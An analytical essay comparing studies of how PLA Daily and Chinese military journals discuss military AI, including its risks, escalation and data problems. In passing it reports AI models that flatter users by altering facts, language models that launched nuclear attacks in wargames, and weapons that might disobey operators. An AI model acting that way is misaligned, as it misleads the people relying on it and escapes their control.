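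Wang and colleagues built their list of journals by snowballing, adding new ones as their reading led to them. Each had published several AI articles by PLA-affiliated authors. Some belong to PLA institutions, such as the Journal of National University of Defense Technology. Others, such as Acta Automatica Sinica, were included because they matter in Chinese AI research or the defense industry and PLA researchers often publish in them. Most of the 16 are engineering or computing journals, and the list does not include China Military Science or Study Times. The study also covered every journal article by the faculty of one college at the National University of Defense Technology. Many journals do not put their full text online, so for some articles Wang and colleagues had only an abstract or summary.

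The choice of journals probably shaped the researchers' main finding, that PLA research on AI concentrates on kill chains. They argue that the journals are representative because the research in them matches the PLA's stated goals. But journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Communication Countermeasures* would publish plenty of work on finding and striking targets whatever the PLA's overall priorities were. A study of *China Military Science* over the same nineteen months might have found more about command and strategy.

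Wang and colleagues also found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, and many articles and news stories about AI in education and simulated training. On faster decision cycles and cooperating machines, PLA publications offered only conceptual discussion, with no concrete applications or results. The choice of journals is less likely to explain this difference, because the comparison covers both research and news. The systems may not have been ready, or the PLA may have kept them secret, since a report on an automated warehouse reveals much less than one on a working drone swarm. Wang and colleagues also point to the audience as a reason, because news reports have to follow the Party's positions more closely than research does and may omit weaknesses that the Party finds inconvenient.

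Their study includes news suggesting that work was under way despite the silence. In January 2026, after their review period, state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had been testing swarm software on real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200 of them.

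## Candor: which risks each publication names

Candor here means how openly a text names risks, failures and the PLA's own weaknesses. Readers commonly expect more of it from journals than from PLA Daily, with good reason. PLA Daily is the Central Military Commission's newspaper and goes to every squad, while a journal article reaches a small circle of specialists. CSET also argues that authors writing for other Chinese defense experts are unlikely to misrepresent a technology on purpose.

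How well the expectation holds depends on whom a writer would embarrass by naming the risk. A writer who says image recognition is easy to fool criticizes a technology that every military uses. One who says the PLA's sensors are poor criticizes the PLA, and one who says officers falsify reports for fear of a purge criticizes Xi.

### Technical failure

PLA Daily is about as frank about technical failure as the journals are. Takagi, a Japanese colonel, surveyed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023 to test some American experts' suspicion that Chinese theorists overlook AI's weaknesses (*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). Of these, 132 dealt with military uses of AI, and many discussed what could go wrong.

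Some writers warned that a language model such as ChatGPT predicts the next word from its training data, cannot recognize its own errors, and gives random answers on military subjects that the data did not cover. They also worried about battlefield data, because intercepted messages and reconnaissance reports arrive without the labels that machine learning needs, and the enemy mixes false data with true to deceive. Some concluded that methods that work for speech recognition or self-driving cars have limits in war.

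CNA found similar warnings in its earlier sample of 52 articles. In a 2020 PLA Daily article, "Military Intelligentization Also Has 'Shortcomings'", Luo Fengqi pointed out that AI depends on electricity, networks and command centers, all of which an enemy can attack, and that it may fail against unfamiliar tactics. Lim cites more recent articles warning that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that another PLA Daily article described AI models altering facts to suit their users' biases as a "severe threat".

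The journals name much the same failures in more technical language. Writers whose articles CSET examined in its 2020 study of 58 articles worried about adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err. CSET's 2024 study of 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 groups the complaints under headings such as explainability, robustness and bias. Some writers feared that commanders would not trust a recommendation the software could not explain.

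The journals go further than PLA Daily in proposing remedies. Wang and colleagues describe researchers who lacked data from underwater operations or air combat and suggested using synthetic data, models with fewer parameters, or extra training on small samples. Scholars at the PLA's Army Research Institute developed a framework for rating how vulnerable various PLA AI systems are. The journal writers go into more depth than the newspaper's, but they are no more willing to admit that AI fails.

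Ethical problems also appear in the newspapers, and CNA found them in 11 of the 52 articles it reviewed. Writers said that autonomous weapons may not distinguish civilians from soldiers and that remote operators may grow numb to killing. They also feared that responsibility for a weapon would be spread among so many people that nobody would feel guilty. In a 2020 PLA Daily article, Chen Dongheng and Li Xinan illustrated the danger with an American example, which carried little risk for them. They claimed that a third of the people killed in recent American drone strikes overseas were civilians.

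### The PLA's own shortcomings

The journals do seem franker here. Of the 130 articles in CSET's 2024 study, 59 discussed obstacles to developing and fielding military AI, many of them China's own. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Others noted that China has little combat data because it has not fought a war in over four decades, and that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real combat. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance judged Chinese sensors well below the best foreign ones. Authors also complained that the PLA lacked common standards and had no settled way of testing intelligent weapons. Researchers at Tsinghua University, writing in National Defense Science & Technology, called China's military AI "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers. CSET thinks this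 may be overstated.

But much of this frankness comes from outside the PLA. Only 20 of the 59 articles had authors affiliated with the PLA or its academies. Another 16 came from the defense industry and 12 from civilian universities, and most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. An executive who says that Chinese sensors are poor may be asking for government support, as the vice chairman was, and risks less than an officer who says the same about their own service. The Dalian paper shows, though, that PLA authors could make such criticisms too.

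CSET's way of counting also makes the journals look franker. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, CSET treated recommendations as evidence of weakness. If an author wrote that China should develop better data links, CSET took this as a sign that the existing ones were inadequate. The inference is reasonable, but applying it to PLA Daily would reveal many more admissions there too, including every recommendation in the newspaper's 2019 series on military data.

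Authors can also have a motive for admitting weakness. CSET's 2020 study found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because of outdated projections, and often used the perceived gap with the United States to argue for faster research and more investment. The same experts reported shortages of data, advanced chips and technically literate personnel. These complaints are more useful to a foreign analyst than general statements that China is behind, because they identify specific problems.

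PLA Daily's writers criticize people more openly than equipment. The newspaper has long allowed criticism of commanders' abilities. In a 2025 article that Wang and colleagues quote, the author compares new equipment to a violin, which is only as good as its player. Any military would face most of the dangers that Takagi lists from the 2023 articles. Foreign readers who want to know which Chinese systems work badly will learn more from the journals.

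### Escalation and loss of control

Some PLA Daily articles are strikingly open about the danger that AI might start or widen a war, so the expectation is least accurate on that risk.

In the articles from 2017 to 2020 that CNA studied, some writers expected cheap robots to make war more likely by reducing its cost. Others thought AI would make it easier to strike first, and one, on China Military Online, called this ability the "eternal winning mechanism" in warfare. CNA found no discussion of whether a first strike might escalate a conflict. By 2023, according to Takagi, PLA Daily's writers were warning that unmanned weapons could disobey their operators or begin a war that nobody intended. They also feared that operations would move faster than political leaders could decide, letting a crisis get out of control.

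Takagi counted the articles on each use of AI, such as 40 on military decision-making, but gave no count for any of the dangers. His study therefore shows that editors let writers raise escalation, but not how often they did. Naming the dangers did not make the writers cautious, and many expected AI to bring new forms of war in which today's problems would no longer matter. One article compared these problems to the manure left by London's 300,000 horses, which stopped being a problem when cars replaced carriages.

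The most searching article is Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, from January 2025. Rong and Hu accept that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could reduce miscalculation, which some historians regard as the main cause of war, but they think it could also make leaders overconfident. They argue that if AGI favors the attacker, the best defense is to strike first, which raises the risk of war. They also think countries that lag behind are likely to send immature weapons into battle.

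Rong and Hu then describe a dilemma about deterrence. The weapons deter an enemy much less if humans keep the authority to fire, but giving machines that authority lets them decide who lives and dies. Rong and Hu mention wargaming research in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral posture. They also cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent, and they ask whether humans could truly control such a system.

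The two prominent PLA scholars leave that question open, and they phrase most of the article's boldest points as questions too. This lets them raise the possibility of losing control without saying that any Chinese program should slow down. Their conclusion recommends both embracing the technology and being cautious, and ends with the need to guard against an adversary's surprise attack. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in the PLA's later discussions, which turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of the Chinese model DeepSeek.

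*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), an article in the journal International Affairs, quotes a journal article that Hu published in 2016, soon after AlphaGo's victory. There Hu warned against haste but was more worried about delay, because a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up. Nine years later, Hu asked in the newspaper whether humans could stay in control. This runs against the usual expectation that journals are more candid than newspapers. The technology had changed a great deal in the meantime, so the two texts do not show that Hu had more freedom in the newspaper than in the journal, but they do show that Hu could raise the question of control in the newspaper.

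An earlier PLA Daily article, written by Yuan Yi in October 2019, seems to have gone beyond official policy. Yuan proposed that a major power should be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively, but did not say which power. According to CNA, China supported a ban at the United Nations in 2018 only on lethal weapons that operate with no human control at all.

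The journals often discuss the risk of escalation. The experts in CSET's 2020 study most often argued that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate. They worried in particular that American advances would overwhelm China's air defenses or leave China too little time to respond to an attack. Most of the scholars cited in CSET's 2024 study also expected emerging technologies to encourage preemptive strikes and arms races. A Lawfare article describing a review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles reports fears of rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war.

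### Why the studies disagree about escalation

In the PLA publications they reviewed, Wang and colleagues found little about escalation, uncontrolled AI, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They call these omissions potential blind spots. Their finding seems to contradict both Takagi and CSET, but the studies chose their texts very differently.

| Study | Texts from | How the texts were chosen | Escalation or loss of control |
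|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (2020) | 2016 to 2020 | Journal articles on AI and future weapons, assessed partly for their views on strategic stability | A leading concern |
| CSET (2024) | 2020 to 2022 | CNKI search pairing AI with words such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon" | A concern of most scholars cited |
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 1988 to 2022 | CNKI articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title | Caution of any kind rare |
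| Takagi | 2023 | Every PLA Daily article on military theory | Named, but not counted |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2024 to July 2025 | 16 mostly engineering and computing journals, plus a keyword search of news media | Little |

The choice of texts is probably the main explanation, as it probably was for the emphasis on kill chains. A search for "strategic stability" will find authors who think something threatens it, while authors in engineering journals have no reason to discuss how a crisis might spread.

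*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* is a useful check on CSET's 2024 study because it used the same database and covers overlapping years. Its search terms did not favor articles about deterrence, and the 140 articles it found overwhelmingly urged China to embrace AI quickly. It names one exception, a 2022 article in the magazine Military Digest in which Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The overall result counts against the idea that journals are generally franker about risk. It does not refute CSET, though, since an author can list the dangers of AI weapons and still want them soon. CSET says that most of the writers it studied favored developing them.

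It may also matter that Wang and colleagues concentrated on writers with PLA ties, while CSET included many civilians. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may leave some of these subjects to safety researchers outside the military, and CSET's mix of writers is consistent with that. But CSET does not report separately how many of the PLA writers it included wrote about escalation, so the suggestion is hard to test.

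It is also possible that PLA writers really did discuss escalation less after 2023. The lack of any follow-up to Rong and Hu's article suggests this. But no study here used the same method before and after that date, so a change in the PLA's debate is hard to distinguish from a change in what foreign researchers read.

Wang and colleagues also raise the possibilities that PLA researchers do not appreciate these risks, or that the PLA confines discussion of them to classified or internal journals. Foreign readers cannot check the second possibility. Public discussion was evidently not forbidden in 2023, or in January 2025, when Rong and Hu's article appeared midway through the period that Wang and colleagues reviewed. More specific discussion, such as how a particular PLA system might set off a crisis, could well be internal.

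Chinese military writers do express some concern about escalation, often in criticism of the US military. Wang and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which Shi Haiming and two co-authors warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", evidently the United States, to intervene abroad.

### What is known about the other publications

No study appears to code PLA Daily and the journals by one scheme. CNA came closest by applying a single set of themes to six outlets, but all six are newspapers and it did not report separate results for each. Any ranking of the publications by candor therefore depends on comparing studies that address different questions and cover different years.

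The evidence on Study Times, the Party School's paper, is a few articles. CNA cites one of them, by Chen Dongheng in March 2020, among those arguing that cheap robotic systems make war more likely. The two China Military Science articles that CNA cites, from 2014 and 2017, are about conflict in cyberspace. CNA uses them as sources for the idea of falsifying an enemy's data to cause errors of judgment, which treats bad data as a weapon rather than a weakness of one's own. Two articles are far too few to characterize the journal. National Defense Reference is not a main source for any of these studies, so they give little basis for calling it franker or more guarded than PLA Daily.

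### Faults caused by politics

Lim looked in PLA Daily for the argument that purges could lead military software to give commanders bad advice, and did not find it. An officer who has watched superiors disappear in a purge may report that a unit is ready when it is not. If the PLA feeds that report into software that advises commanders, the advice will be bad.

PLA Daily discusses both the quality of AI data and false reporting. Lim counted some 340 articles that link AI to training data or data quality, including 9 in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. The phrase for data fabrication (数据造假) appeared 6 times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, and 50 to 70 articles a year mention false or concealed reporting. But Lim tried several combinations of search terms and found no article that connected the pressure to misreport during a purge with the data that military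 AI depends on. Articles that covered both subjects were about fraud in civilian statistics, manipulation by an enemy or technical flaws in datasets.

The gap matters more for software that relies on readiness assessments, logistics data or personnel records, because officers' false reports would end up in its data. Those reports would have much less effect on a system that recognizes targets from sensor data.

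Lim gives two readings of the silence. The weaker reading is that PLA professionals may understand the problem but cannot publish it, because they would be blaming the Commission chairman's own campaign in the Commission's newspaper. The stronger reading is that the PLA has not recognized the problem at all. Lim says open sources cannot settle the question and does not rely on the stronger reading.

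The weaker reading seems more likely. In late 2025 the Commission's new disciplinary rules warned units not to fake their combat readiness or training results, so the leadership knows that units falsify them. The effect on software is easy to infer from that, and the newspaper's writers already understand that bad data produces bad models. A keyword search could also miss an author who made the point indirectly, as a careful officer probably would.

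Even so, Lim argues that the silence does harm. Officers cannot debate a problem or spread a remedy in a newspaper that will not name the problem. They might do so in internal publications or classified reports, but those would have to pass through the same chain of command that punishes unwelcome news.

Wang and colleagues found no PLA journal articles or reports specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI, although other parts of the government were issuing rules on AI-generated content, including penalties for content that defames the PLA. They suggest that the PLA may assume any AI it uses will be politically reliable.

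It is unknown whether the journals are franker than PLA Daily about political causes, because Lim searched only the newspaper. The causes of bad data that CSET reports from the journals are practical, such as paper records and poor tracking of what data the PLA holds. CSET cautions that as China's political system tightens, experts may find it harder to express views that differ from the Party's. Authors may censor themselves, and the state may remove entire publications, which would distort any collection of articles a foreign researcher assembles. A researcher who finds nothing about purges in the journals on CNKI cannot tell whether nobody wrote about them or the articles were removed.
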